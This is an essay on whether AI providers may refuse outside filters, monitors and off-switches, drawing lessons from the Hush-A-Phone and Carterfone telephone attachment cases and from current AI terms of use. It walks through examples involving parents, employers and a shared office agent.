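# Who may attach controls to AI services: lessons from the telephone attachment disputes

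## What a foreign attachment was, and what the question is for AI

A foreign attachment was any device, not supplied by the telephone company, that a customer connected to a telephone or its line. The phrase comes from the Bell System, the group of companies under the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) that ran most American telephone service until its breakup in 1984. Bell forbade foreign attachments for most of the twentieth century. Between 1956 and the late 1970s, a federal appeals court and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates interstate telephone service, replaced the ban with a procedure for telling harmful devices from harmless ones.

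A similar dispute has begun over artificial intelligence. Some people who use an AI model, or are responsible for others who use it, want to add their own filter, monitor or off-switch. The model runs on a company's computers, and the company may refuse. There is no settled rule about when it should be able to refuse.

### Telephone service around 1950

A household that wanted a telephone in 1950 applied to the one company that served its town. The company ran a wire to the house, installed a telephone, and charged a monthly rate. The company owned the telephone, and customers rented it and could not modify it (Tran, 2019, *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*). Many households shared a line with their neighbours, and Bell advertised "fewer parties on the line" as one of its improvements in *1949 Was Another Good Year for Telephone Users*.

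In 1950 the country had 42.9 million telephones, 35.3 million of them Bell's, and about 65 percent of families had service. These figures are from The Inventions of Men's *1950* (2012), a blog's copy of what appears to be a yearbook article; Tran gives the same number for Bell. Bell's share was about 82 percent. Smaller companies served the remaining places, so a customer who disliked the local company's terms could only give up the telephone or move to another town. Bell also made the equipment. Shortly before the breakup, AT&T still held more than 85 percent of local service and, through its subsidiary Western Electric, 82 percent of the market for telephone equipment, according to Lawrence's *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*.

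Those terms were in a tariff, a schedule of prices and conditions that the telephone company filed with a regulator and that bound customers without negotiation. One condition barred any device "not furnished by the telephone company", and a customer who ignored it could lose service. Tran finds the ban in private contracts with subscribers as early as 1899 and in Bell's state tariffs from 1913, though the website History of Computer Communications dates the tariff from 1911. Bell's companies read the ban very broadly, applying it even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth, according to that website.

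A telephone company was a common carrier, a business legally required to serve everyone on just, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A customer or manufacturer could therefore complain to the regulator that a condition in the tariff was unjust or unreasonable, and the company had to defend the condition.

Most of the disputes concerned terminal equipment, the apparatus at the customer's end of the line, which included the telephone itself and, later, modems and answering machines. In Arizona, the telephone company had a monopoly on supplying this equipment until 1968, at rates that a state commission regulated (Arizona Court of Appeals, 1982). Two small devices helped end this arrangement. The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto the mouthpiece so that people nearby could not overhear, and its maker won *Hush-a-phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956) in the D.C. Circuit.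 The Carterfone, which joined a telephone call to a two-way radio, was the subject of the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968).

### An AI service today

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the software that uses them to produce text, pictures or computer code. A provider is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that runs a model on its own computers and sells or gives access to it. Customers never receive a copy of these companies' leading models. They send requests and receive the output, much as telephone subscribers paid to use a machine that belonged to someone else.

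There are two main ways to access an AI model. Most people use an app, free or by subscription, such as ChatGPT. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) point out in *AI Neutrality* that such a product combines an application with an underlying model, and that the same companies sell the model separately to other businesses. Those businesses connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model, and the provider usually charges by use. In an example from Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a startup with a medical diagnostics tool writes code that sends requests to the model and receives the results. It buys access because building its own model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

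The two routes can come with different contracts. According to a Loyal Agents survey of OpenAI's terms, the company's agreement for its API and business products expressly excludes consumer ChatGPT. Anyone asking whether a provider allows an outside control first has to find out which contract governs the account.

Another layer of software, called a harness, often sits on top. It runs a model in a loop, gives it tools such as a web browser or access to files, and decides which of its proposed actions to carry out. "AI agent" usually means the model and harness together. OpenClaw, an open-source example that appeared in November 2025, runs on the user's own computer (Krebs on Security, 2026). FitzGerald (2026) writes in *OpenClaw Shows AI Agents Don't Need to Be Vertically Integrated* that the user can switch from Claude to ChatGPT or the Chinese model DeepSeek with a one-line command, so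 OpenClaw does not depend on any one provider.

For AI services, the closest equivalent to a tariff is the provider's terms of use. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) observe that these terms commonly prohibit activities from building competing models to spreading disinformation, but they doubt that the terms have much force. Providers do not file these terms with a regulator for review, as AT&T filed its tariffs with the FCC. In *Rise of the Knowmebots*, Whitt (2025) writes that the owner of a web API can dictate its terms and change them alone, and asks whether AI interfaces would be any different. AI providers are also not common carriers. Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to impose a related duty, which would bar a provider from discriminating unreasonably among similar customers, because current law has no such requirement.

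On the other hand, an AI customer has more alternatives than a telephone subscriber had. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on model APIs in 2025, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. Some developers also publish their models' weights. Subject to the licence, anyone with suitable computers can run such a model themselves and add a filter without asking permission. The attachment question is therefore hard only when the model stays with the provider.

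### Filters, monitors and off-switches

A control, as the word is used here, is a filter, monitor or off-switch that restricts, records or stops what an AI service does.

A filter restricts what passes between the user and the model, in either direction. A school might install one that removes pupils' names and home addresses from their questions before the questions leave the school. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, recalls earlier proposals, from around 2019, to let social media users choose filters from third parties instead of relying on the platform's own.

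A monitor records activity without blocking any of it. For example, an employer might log each file that an AI coding assistant opens on the firm's computers, so that someone can check the log if a file goes missing.

An off-switch stops the service or cuts off its ability to act. For example, a person who lets an agent do the weekly shopping might run a program that cancels the agent's access to the payment card once it has spent a hundred dollars. Many products combine functions. A filter that keeps a list of what it blocked is also a monitor, and anyone assessing such a product has to look at each function separately.

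People want these things for different reasons. A user may want to keep private details from the provider, or to limit what an agent does in the user's name. Parents, schools and employers want to govern somebody else's use, generally on accounts or machines that they pay for. An outside auditor or researcher wants evidence of how a service behaves, often across many users, and may not be an ordinary customer of the provider. Whitt quotes a federal statute from the 1990s that supports some of these aims by making it US policy to encourage technology that gives individuals, families and schools more control over what they receive online. But a statement of policy does not create a right to connect, and Whitt finds no explicit right of that sort for AI systems.

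Governments may want any of the three controls, but they can also give orders directly. In 2026 a US export-control directive suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's most capable models, according to Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem*. This is closer to telling Bell to disconnect a subscriber than to attaching something to the line, though a foreign customer would have noticed little difference.

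The telephone cases concerned subscribers who used devices on their own calls, so they are most relevant to users who want a control for personal use. An employer's monitor differs from a cup over a telephone mouthpiece because it records other people's conversations.

All of these are outside controls, meaning that someone other than the provider makes or runs them. Providers offer controls too, such as parental settings, spending limits and activity logs for administrators. But a provider can change or withdraw its own settings whenever it likes, and it may have reasons to make them weak. A company that charges by use, for example, earns money from the requests that a customer's off-switch would prevent. Telephone companies also offered their own switches for keeping noise out of a call, and the judges of the D.C. Circuit thought this was a poor reason to disregard what a rival device could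 do. Still, a good setting may be all that a particular parent or employer needs, and it takes much less effort than a dispute.

An outside control also needs a connection point, a place between the user and the model where someone can insert it. This could be the user's own computer, the traffic through an API, or the harness. A filter on a school's network can work without the provider's help, as long as the provider does not block it. A monitor that reads what happens inside the provider's systems needs the provider's cooperation.

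### The comparison in print, and the events behind it

Lawrence, a US Justice Department official writing in a personal capacity in 2024, compared AT&T's rule with the app stores and restrictive licences that model developers might come to use to control applications. Goodman named the Carterfone decision as the precedent for the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026), which would let users bring AI agents of their choice to large online platforms. Ramzanali and Rajan likened neutrality for AI models to older telephone rules. All four write mainly about competition and consumer choice, and none of them works out what the attachment cases imply for a filter, a monitor or an off-switch on a model.

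The Warner draft comes closest. According to Goodman, it would require, among other things, reliable records of what an agent did and a kill-switch that lets the user withdraw consent. Goodman doubts that the technology is ready either to keep such records or to verify them. But the duty to open an interface applies to platforms such as large online shops when they deal with a user's agent, and does not require model providers to accept someone else's controls.

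Meanwhile, companies have been refusing connections. Lawfare reports that Amazon blocks ChatGPT and other AI tools from its site. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, the maker of a coding assistant, five days' notice that it was ending access to some of its Claude models, after reports that OpenAI would buy the company. In January 2026 Anthropic moved against outside harnesses that used Claude without authorisation. Ramzanali and Rajan treat both episodes as problems of competition, and neither was a dispute over a safety control. They matter here because a user whose filter or off-switch is built into a harness loses either that control or the model when the provider shuts the harness out.

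The table also includes the first official step after Carterfone, when the FCC considered AT&T's rewritten conditions in *American Telephone and Telegraph Co. "Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968).

| Date | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 1899 | Bell's contracts with subscribers already contain a ban on attachments, by Tran's account. |
| November 1956 | The D.C. Circuit sets aside the FCC's ruling against the Hush-A-Phone. |
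| June 1968 | The FCC strikes down the ban in the Carterfone case. |
| December 1968 | The FCC lets AT&T's new tariffs admit customers' own terminal equipment, on conditions. |
| 1975 | The FCC adopts Part 68 of its rules, under which approved types of equipment may connect directly. |
| June 2025 | Anthropic cuts Windsurf's access to Claude models, as Ramzanali and Rajan recount. |
| January 2026 | Anthropic acts against unauthorised outside harnesses. |
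| June 2026 | The Office of Senator Mark Warner releases its draft bill on users' AI agents. |

### The question and the order of decision

When may a provider refuse a control that someone else wants to attach to its AI service, and what must it show in order to refuse?

The provider's strongest argument is that it is responsible for the whole service and cannot keep it safe and working for everyone if outsiders may insert parts it has not tested and cannot repair. The user's strongest argument is that people may use what they pay for in ways that are, in the D.C. Circuit's words, "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental", and that a control that limits only the user's own use fits that description.

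Both can be right about different devices. The provider's argument depends on the attachment having effects beyond the person who chose it, and the user's argument depends on its having none. For any particular control that is largely a question of fact, which is why the telephone regulators ended up with a procedure and not with a general verdict for one side. Applied to AI, the procedure runs in this order:

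1. Find out who wrote the rule against the attachment, and whether anyone outside the company can review it.
2. Ask whom the attachment affects. Damage to the shared system, its staff, its billing or its other users (network harm) counts differently from a cost that falls only on the person who chose the device.
3. Separate the harmful devices from the harmless ones, and refuse only the harmful.
4. Test the provider's claims of harm against evidence.
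5. If some protection is necessary, choose its form: a connector that the provider supplies and charges for, or registration, under which anyone may connect a type of device that has passed published technical limits.
6. Work through the particular control, because a filter, a monitor and an off-switch each touch the service in a different way.
7. If the provider still refuses, look for a legal power that can require access.
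8. Where similar requests keep arriving, write a standard, so that the next applicant does not have to start again from the beginning.

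## Establish who wrote the ban and who can review it

The first step in judging a refusal is to find the rule behind it and who wrote it. A company cannot waive a rule that a government imposed, so complaining to the company won't help. But it can make an exception to its own rule whenever it chooses, and it is fair to ask for its reasons. Bell wrote its own ban on telephone attachments, although for some years its tariff suggested otherwise.

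### From a contract to a federal filing

The ban spread from the contracts of 1899 and the state tariffs of 1913 to Bell's state and interstate tariffs generally, as Tran recounts. The Communications Act of 1934 required every common carrier to file its schedules with the FCC, so the ban became part of a federal filing.

The ban prohibited customers from attaching or connecting any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the telephone company" to the company's facilities, "whether physically, by induction or otherwise". Induction carries a signal through a magnetic field without a wire, so a device that sat next to a telephone could break the rule. Another version also barred equipment "used in connection" with the company's own. Neither version made an exception for harmless devices.

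The same clause, which the FCC reprinted in its Carterfone decision, also set the penalties. The company could remove or disconnect the device, suspend service while the device stayed attached, or terminate service.

Bell was fairly mild with people who used the Hush-A-Phone. It asked them to take the cup off, and it might warn those who refused that they could lose their service. It also told vendors that the device broke the tariff, and some distributors stopped selling it. Losing distributors probably hurt the manufacturer more than any disconnection, since only about 40,000 of the cups were in use by early 1950. Bell was harsher with the Carterfone. By Tran's account, Bell employees cut off service whenever they found one. Bell could do all this without a court order because it controlled the line.

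### Bell's reasons and its interests

AT&T told the FCC that the telephone companies were responsible for establishing, operating and improving the whole system, and so needed absolute control over the quality, installation and maintenance of every part. It argued that outside equipment would divide that responsibility, and that independent manufacturers would slow improvements by resisting any change that made their products obsolete.

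AT&T also argued at the 1950 hearings that the Hush-A-Phone distorted speech and that anyone in the country might receive a call from someone using one, according to History of Computer Communications' *Carterfone, ATT and the FCC 1948-1967*. The person at the other end would get a worse call because of a device they had not chosen.

Bell also had money at stake, because a successful outside device could cost it a telephone rental or cost its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, a sale. The Truman administration sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T, but the Eisenhower administration ended the suit in 1956, and AT&T kept its manufacturer. The telephone companies allowed their own interconnecting devices on the network but forbade Carter's.

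A safety argument can be true even when the company making it has a commercial interest, since a company that has to repair the line has good reason to care what is attached to it. But the interest is a reason to ask for evidence, and the Communications Act gave outsiders a way to do so.

### Why the tariff was open to challenge

The most important sections of the Act were 201(b) and 202(a). Section 201(b) required a carrier's charges, practices, classifications and regulations to be "just and reasonable", and declared unlawful any that were not. These "regulations" included the company's own rules, such as the attachment ban. Section 202(a) prohibited unjust or unreasonable discrimination in like service, as well as undue preference for any person or place.

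The Hush-A-Phone Corporation and its president relied on the Act when they complained in December 1948, joined by manufacturers, distributors, sellers and users of the device. Carter filed a formal complaint under section 208 of the Act in 1966, after the FCC had ordered a hearing on its own motion.

A tariff was nevertheless harder to escape than an ordinary contract. Tran notes that courts treat an FCC-approved tariff as law that conclusively settles the rights of carrier and customer. It therefore mattered whether the FCC had adopted the ban or had only let Bell file it.

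The record was confusing about who had written the ban. After the Hush-A-Phone ruling, AT&T filed a revised tariff in April 1957 that allowed some devices for the customer's convenience, but still excluded any that needed a direct electrical connection or that joined the telephone to another communications line. The tariff carried a note that AT&T had filed it in compliance with an FCC order. The FCC announced that it had "elected to permit" the revision, and for years it cited the prohibitions in replies to inquiries without questioning them. The examiner who first heard the Carterfone evidence relied partly on this history when he found that the ban had been lawful in the past.

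The Commission overruled him. It found that the note about compliance was incorrect and that "the tariff was the carrier's own". If the Commission had prescribed the rule, it would have been lawful and the carrier would have had to follow it. But the Commission had only allowed the rule to take effect, so the rule remained open to complaint, and the Commission could find that it had been unlawful from the start. It did not matter that the telephone companies had not known the Carterfone was harmless, since they had barred it without regard to its effects.

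The same check is useful when an AI provider says the law or a regulator requires it to refuse a control. The provider should be able to name the law and the part that applies. Some orders do leave it no choice, such as the 2026 export-control directive on Anthropic's models. But a regulator does not require a policy just by not objecting to it.

Even with the right to complain, challengers waited years for relief. The Hush-A-Phone Corporation waited seven years for the FCC to rule against it and almost another year for the court to reverse that ruling. Carter began selling his device in 1959 and won in 1968.

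### What AI providers' terms forbid

The same program can fall under a provider's consumer or business contract. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code, its coding tool, when someone uses it through a personal subscription, and its commercial terms when they use it through the API.

The table gives the clauses most likely to affect an outside control. OpenAI's clauses come from its *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and from the May 2025 version of its business agreement. Anthropic's consumer clauses come from its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Its business clauses come from ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, an entry on a website that tracks companies' contracts, and from a clause that ConductAtlas quotes. Henderson and Lemley quote the clauses from Google, Midjourney and Microsoft. A dash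 means the quoted clauses do not address the point.

| Contract and version | Automated access | Third-party software | Interference with safeguards | Testing or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumer, January 1, 2026 | No automatic or programmatic extraction of data or output | No general ban, but users may not share login details or let others use the account | No bypassing of protective measures, safety mitigations or rate limits | No reverse engineering; an employer may control accounts opened with its email addresses |
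| OpenAI, business and API, May 2025 | Allowed through the API; no extraction of data by other routes | Customers may build the API into their own applications, but may not trade API keys | Same as consumer terms | No reverse engineering; customers may ask for security audit reports once a year |
| Anthropic, consumer, October 8, 2025 | No bots or scripts, except with an API key or explicit permission | At the user's own risk; no sharing of login details or accounts | No bypassing of systems or protective measures | No reverse engineering or scraping; an employer may monitor linked accounts |
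| Anthropic, commercial and API, June 17, 2025 | Allowed through the API | No competing products; no resale without approval | – | No reverse engineering or duplication |
| Google, Gemini API, February 5, 2025 | Allowed through the API | No models that compete with the service | – | No reverse engineering or extraction of any component |
| Midjourney, February 5, 2025 | No automated tools | No competing products | – | No reverse engineering |
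| Microsoft Copilot, July 30, 2024 | – | No use of the service or its data to create, train or improve another AI service | – | – |

Providers revise these documents often. By May 2026, OpenAI's business agreement carried a later date, December 1, 2025, according to ConductAtlas (2026). In a dispute, both sides need the version that applied on the day of the refusal.

None of these clauses mentions an outside filter, monitor or off-switch. Bell banned every device it had not supplied, whereas AI providers ban particular acts, so whether their terms allow a control largely depends on how it is built. Suppose a parent wants to limit a fifteen-year-old's use of ChatGPT. A program that closes the browser at 9 p.m. does not seem to breach any of OpenAI's terms. A program that copies every conversation to the parent's phone could count as automatic extraction of output, and if it needs the child's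 password, it also conflicts with the rule against sharing login details.

The clauses on safeguards should seldom trouble someone who wants to add a restriction, because an extra filter leaves the provider's own filters in place. They are a bigger problem for an outside auditor testing whether those filters can fail. Anthropic also forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to harm, including harm to its reputation, which an unfavourable audit might cause. Midjourney once warned in its terms that it would "come find" people whose knowing infringement cost it money. Researchers investigating whether image models produced infringing pictures objected to the warning's chilling effect, and Midjourney later removed it.

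The bans on competition may cover more controls than the providers intended. Many filters are AI models, and a developer might want to train one on a chatbot's answers. Microsoft's wording appears to forbid this even if the filter does not compete with Copilot. A provider that sells its own monitoring tools could also argue that an outside monitor is a competing product. Of the clauses in the table, the bans on competition come closest to protecting the kind of interest that Bell had in Western Electric.

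### What the API leaves open

The API terms allow much of what the consumer terms forbid. OpenAI lets business customers build its models into their own applications and offer them to others. A school could therefore run its own chat program, with a filter between the pupils and the model, without asking for special permission. Anthropic has separate terms, the *U.S. K-12 Terms of Service*, for schools that use its API.

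This route requires the school to build or buy a program, pay by use, and do without the provider's own app. The difference in price can be large. TBPN Digest's *Anthropic blocks Claude consumer OAuth tokens from use in third-party agents* (2026) reported that when Anthropic barred subscription logins from outside agents such as OpenClaw in February 2026, those agents' users had to move to full API prices.

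A business whose outside filter rewrites the model's answers may also lose protection against intellectual property claims, even though nothing forbids the filter. OpenAI promises to cover its API and enterprise customers if someone claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but its *Service terms* (2026) exclude cases where someone has modified the output or combined it with another company's products.

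Employers can often avoid the problem by using the provider's own controls. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may be able to read and remove employees' content and see logs of their use. The employer must obtain any consent this requires. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* require a business to tell its staff that they are using an administered service.

OpenAI also makes users responsible for overseeing its agents, including setting limits and reviewing what the agents do. Someone who wants to attach a spending limit or an activity log can reasonably argue that OpenAI asked for this oversight. "Sign in with ChatGPT" may be one authorised route, since it lets outside developers connect their tools to users' accounts on terms OpenAI sets.

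### Who can review the terms

OpenAI gives individuals at least thirty days' notice of changes to its terms that materially harm them, and other changes apply as soon as it posts them. Anthropic may revise its consumer terms at its discretion, and a customer who keeps using the service accepts the new version. In both cases, someone who disagrees has to stop using the service. It is reasonable for the companies to want this freedom, because new kinds of misuse appear quickly and a review as slow as the Hush-A-Phone case would come too late to stop them. But a control that the terms allow now may breach them two months later.

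A customer whose account OpenAI has suspended can appeal to the company's support team. After that, the dispute usually goes to private arbitration, unless the customer opted out within thirty days of opening the account or the claim is small enough for small claims court. Customers must bring their cases individually, and OpenAI's liability is limited to $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. OpenAI's business customers must also arbitrate, and so must Anthropic's, according to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas.

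An arbitrator is a weaker reviewer than the FCC was. The FCC could ask whether a rule was just and reasonable, while an arbitrator will mostly ask whether the contract allowed what the company did. The FCC also struck down the attachment ban for everyone, because an exception for the Carterfone alone would have left other device makers to fight the same case again. A parent who wins an arbitration gets a result for only one account. OpenAI's terms allow a court in San Francisco to consider an order that benefits the public, but only after the arbitration has finished.

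### Whether a court would enforce the terms

Most American courts would probably find that a contract exists. Courts generally require only reasonable notice and a conspicuous link to the terms, as Henderson and Lemley explain. A user who clicks to accept is bound. ChatGPT uses a notice near the sign-in button, which is less certain to bind the user but is often sufficient. Providers are also generally free to refuse access.

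Henderson and Lemley's doubts are about particular terms. A company that can legally refuse to deal with someone can't always impose whatever conditions it likes when it does deal with them, and courts are more suspicious of conditions that restrict competition. In 2024 a federal court allowed a claim to proceed against LinkedIn for allegedly giving better API access to companies that agreed not to compete with it.

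Federal copyright law may also override a contract that would create something like a copyright where none exists. Providers probably have no copyright in what their models produce, and OpenAI's terms give the user whatever rights OpenAI has in the output. This argument would help a user who wants a monitor to keep copies of conversations. It is less likely to help against a ban on bots or shared passwords, since those rules govern access to the service rather than copying. Courts in different parts of the United States disagree about how far copyright law overrides contracts.

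Providers have had little need to settle these questions. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2025, no model developer had sought damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use, though some had suspended accounts. OpenAI, for example, banned a developer who had made a chatbot imitating a presidential candidate. Like Bell, a provider can cut off service first and leave the customer to challenge the decision, so even a user with a strong legal argument may spend months without the service.

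It therefore makes sense to tell the provider how the control works before connecting it, and to ask which clause forbids it and whether any law requires that clause. Anthropic's ban on bots and scripts already exempts access that the company explicitly permits, so it can at least give permission under that clause without rewriting its terms.

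## Ask who is affected by the attachment

Once it is clear that a ban is the company's own rule, the next step is to work out who the device would affect. This question decided the Hush-A-Phone case, in which the FCC and a federal court accepted nearly the same facts but disagreed about whether they amounted to public harm.

### The silencer and the complaint

The Hush-A-Phone, a cup that gave the speaker privacy and kept office noise out of the call, went on sale in 1921. By 1949 the company had sold 125,796 of them, but 84,329 fitted an old pedestal telephone and were no longer in use, according to Tran. That left 41,467, or about one for every 850 Bell telephones that the FCC (1956) counted for 1950.

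Tran showed that the Hush-A-Phone Corporation, not Bell, brought the case. It asked the FCC to order Bell to stop interfering with its sales and to rewrite the tariff so that customers could use the device. Bell relied on warnings, which its repairmen began giving customers in the late 1940s, as Wu (2010) recounts in *The Master Switch*. Popular accounts often say that Bell sued, and Tran found this mistake in several books. In one version, an AT&T lawyer notices an advertisement for the device on a lunchtime walk and goes to the FCC to get rid of it.

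### The tests and the FCC's ruling

The FCC held hearings from January 17 to 26, 1950. According to Pollock's *The Open Revolution*, AT&T brought dozens of attorneys, along with expert witnesses and senior executives. Harry Tuttle, the president of the Hush-A-Phone Corporation, had one lawyer and two acoustics specialists, Leo Beranek and J. C. R. Licklider. According to Russell's *Open Standards and the Digital Age* (2014), they testified that the device would not endanger the Bell System's technical capabilities. Tuttle then telephoned his secretary and had her speak with and without the cup. According to Wu, the cup made her voice sound "boomy", but everyone could still understand her.

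The FCC spent 19 of the 28 pages of its final decision on findings of fact. Tran notes that it described test after test that Bell had run, only to discredit them later. The FCC did accept that the cup could muffle a voice. The loss of intelligibility was negligible in ordinary use, but when the speaker sealed the cup against their face for privacy, the loss could reach 13 decibels. That drop leaves about a twentieth of the sound power, which most people would hear as a little less than half as loud.

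The FCC also found that the cup did no physical damage to the telephone companies' equipment. Bell's only argument to the contrary was that the cup was clumsy and unbalanced, so people would more often fail to hang up properly. The FCC called this kind of objection "largely conjectural" and did not rely on it.

In February 1951 the FCC issued an initial decision in Bell's favour. The head of its own Common Carrier Bureau objected, as did the Hush-A-Phone Corporation, but the final decision in December 1955 also favoured Bell. The FCC accepted that the ban would be unreasonable if the device did not impair telephone service. But it decided that a muffled voice was an impairment, and that this "public detriment" justified the ban despite the benefit of privacy.

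### What the appeal court decided

Three judges of the D.C. Circuit unanimously set the ruling aside in November 1956. The opinion by Bazelon (1956), in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America*, does not dispute the 13 decibels, but notes that the person at the other end of the call was the one who heard the difference. The court reversed because the FCC had written as if the cup harmed the whole telephone system but had made no finding that supported this.

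Bazelon also compared the cup with a hand. Bell agreed that subscribers were entitled to privacy, but said they should get it by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece and speaking quietly. A cupped hand also muffles the voice, and the hand might distort it more, because the Hush-A-Phone had a filter, ducts and holes to let out the low frequencies that build up around an enclosed mouth. Bazelon thought it was neither just nor reasonable to allow the hand and forbid a device that left the hand free to write.

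Bazelon concluded that the tariffs interfered with the subscriber's right to use the telephone in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". A drawback for the user did not count against the device. The FCC had noted that, for people with some head shapes, the earpiece sat badly while the cup was against the mouth, so they heard less well. Bazelon saw no reason why subscribers should not accept that for the sake of privacy.

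This test can protect a device that affects people other than the user. The Hush-A-Phone gave the listener a worse call, which the listener had not chosen. Bazelon treated the listener as part of the conversation and looked for harm to people outside it. He said little about why the listener's loss should be acceptable, and AT&T had a fair point that someone might pay for a long-distance call and get a bad one. But the telephone company had never guaranteed that the person at the other end would speak clearly, and a listener who could not hear could say so or hang up.

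In a footnote, Bazelon noted that the tariff let Bell sell its own devices until the FCC told it to stop, while Tuttle needed the FCC's permission before it could sell competing ones. He said this "seems inherently unfair", though the court did not need to decide the point. An AI provider that releases its own monitoring tool without outside review but makes everyone else wait for approval is open to the same criticism.

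The case then went back to the FCC, which in February 1957 ordered Bell to file new tariffs by May 16. Bell had to permit the Hush-A-Phone and any other device that did not injure its employees, its facilities or the public's use of its services, or impair the operation of the telephone system. The FCC understood the court to mean that a "blanket prohibition" violated the user's rights if it did not separate harmful from harmless devices. The FCC did not define harm more exactly until it adopted Part 68.

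### Using the test

The court's reasoning can serve as a short procedure for an AI control:

1. Name the benefit and the person who gets it. The benefit does not have to be popular. The FCC said that it could not measure public demand for the Hush-A-Phone, and the court did not ask for any such measurement.
2. List everyone the control affects, including the provider's staff, its other customers, and people whose words or data pass through the service.
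3. Ask whether anyone outside the conversation is worse off. If nobody is, the provider should allow the control. If somebody is, ask how badly, and what evidence there is.

It also helps to ask whether the user is already allowed to get the same result without the device, as telephone users could by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. If so, the provider needs to explain what the device adds. Sometimes it adds a great deal, as when a program copies a million chatbot answers that a person would have to copy out by hand.

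A woman recovering from an eating disorder uses a chatbot for recipes and installs a browser extension that blanks out calorie counts on her screen. The extension benefits her and changes nothing for other customers, and it acts only after the provider's computers have produced and sent the answer. She could get the same result by asking her sister to read the recipe aloud and skip those numbers. The extension might also remove a number she needs, such as an oven temperature, but she can decide whether to accept that risk.

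The provider would have little reason to refuse. It could object that its support staff will get complaints about recipes with missing parts. That would burden other people, though probably only slightly, and the staff could ask customers to turn off their extensions before reporting a fault.

A different design could change the answer. If the extension rejects any recipe that mentions calories and asks the chatbot again until it gets one that doesn't, one question might require five requests. Through the API, she would pay for all five. On a flat monthly subscription, the provider would bear the cost, and if many people used the extension, other customers might have to wait longer. Bazelon did not discuss what would happen if every subscriber bought a Hush-A-Phone, and he hardly needed to, because each device affected only the calls made with it. AI customers share computing capacity, so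 it is worth asking what a control would do if thousands of people installed it.

A freelance bookkeeper uses an AI assistant to draft replies to her clients. She installs a program that logs everything she and the model send each other, so that she can trace a mistake later. When she pastes in a client's email about his divorce and his debts, the program logs his words too.

The client takes no part in the bookkeeper's conversation with the model, but he could be harmed if someone steals the log or if she uses it against him. He is also in a weaker position than the person listening to a Hush-A-Phone user, who noticed the muffled voice immediately and could do something about it. The client may never learn that the log exists, and it may last for years.

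So the log does not pass as easily as the recipe filter, but that doesn't mean the provider should be the one to refuse it. The 1957 order protected Bell's staff and facilities, the system, and the public in its use of Bell's services. The client is not using the AI service, and the log does not make it work worse for anyone who is. His complaint is mainly against the bookkeeper, under whatever law governs consent to recording and the handling of personal data. She had his email before she used the AI assistant and could have kept a copy without it. If the provider stores the same chat on its own computers, it also has to explain why her copy is more dangerous. It may be able to, for example if its copy is encrypted and hers is an ordinary text file on a laptop.

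The bookkeeper can avoid much of the problem by changing what the log keeps. If she only wants a record of the model's answers, the program could save those and leave out the emails she pasted in. Some answers will still repeat a client's details, but the log will contain fewer of those details.

Thirty people at a property management firm share an AI agent that answers tenants, books repairs and updates the calendar. One of them wants to add a stop button because last month the agent sent the wrong rent figure to forty tenants before anyone could intervene.

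If the button stops only the tasks she gave the agent, it mostly affects her. If it stops the agent for everyone, her 29 colleagues lose its help too, and a ten-minute stop could mean up to five hours of lost service across the office. A tenant with a burst pipe might also wait longer for a plumber.

Whether the employee's colleagues count as outsiders depends on who asks for the button. To the provider, the firm is one customer. If the firm's managers want a button that stops the whole agent, they may accept the lost time, and the provider should object only if the button affects its own systems or other customers. If the employee installs it without asking, her colleagues have a good complaint, but they should take it to their manager. The provider can reasonably insist that someone with authority over the account approve the button.

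The tenants are outsiders in either case, and the button could help or hurt them. It might save forty people from a wrong rent demand and leave one with a flooded kitchen. The court's phrase is not much help here, because it protects a use with a private benefit and no public detriment but gives no way to weigh a public benefit against a public detriment. The FCC had tried to weigh privacy against lost intelligibility, but the court found no public harm, so it did not need to explain how such a comparison should work.

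### When the person controlled did not choose the control

The test is least useful when one person attaches a control to a service that somebody else uses. Hush-A-Phone users chose to sound muffled in exchange for privacy. When a parent filters a child's chatbot or an employer monitors a worker's, the child or worker is affected by a choice that somebody else made.

The test gives unreasonable results whether we treat the household as a single user or the child as a separate person. If the household is a single user, the parent's peace of mind is a private benefit, and the child's loss of privacy is a harm inside the household, much like the Hush-A-Phone user's poorer hearing. Almost any parental control then passes, including one that shows a father every question his sixteen-year-old asks about violence at home. If the child is a separate person who is worse off and did not agree, almost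 any control that the child dislikes fails, including a bedtime limit for a nine-year-old. Nothing in Bazelon's opinion helps to choose between these readings.

The comparison with a hand is not much better. Few people would object to a parent standing behind a nine-year-old and watching the screen. Doing so for every conversation a sixteen-year-old has would be unreasonable, but software makes such watching easy. Whether a control is acceptable depends on the child's age, what the control reveals, and whether the child knows about it, and none of these was an issue in the telephone case.

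Employees can agree to monitoring, but someone who needs the job may not feel free to refuse. An employer has a legitimate interest in what an AI assistant does with the firm's files. It has a much weaker interest in a medical question that an employee types during lunch, even if the question goes through the same account.

The provider's objection deserves more weight in these cases than it did for the recipe filter. A child is unlikely to know how to complain about a monitor, and the provider may be the only other party that knows it is there. But a provider that sells parents its own tool for reading children's chats cannot plausibly say that all such reading is harmful. It would have to show how its own tool differs, for example by alerting parents only to signs of danger and keeping the rest of the conversation private.

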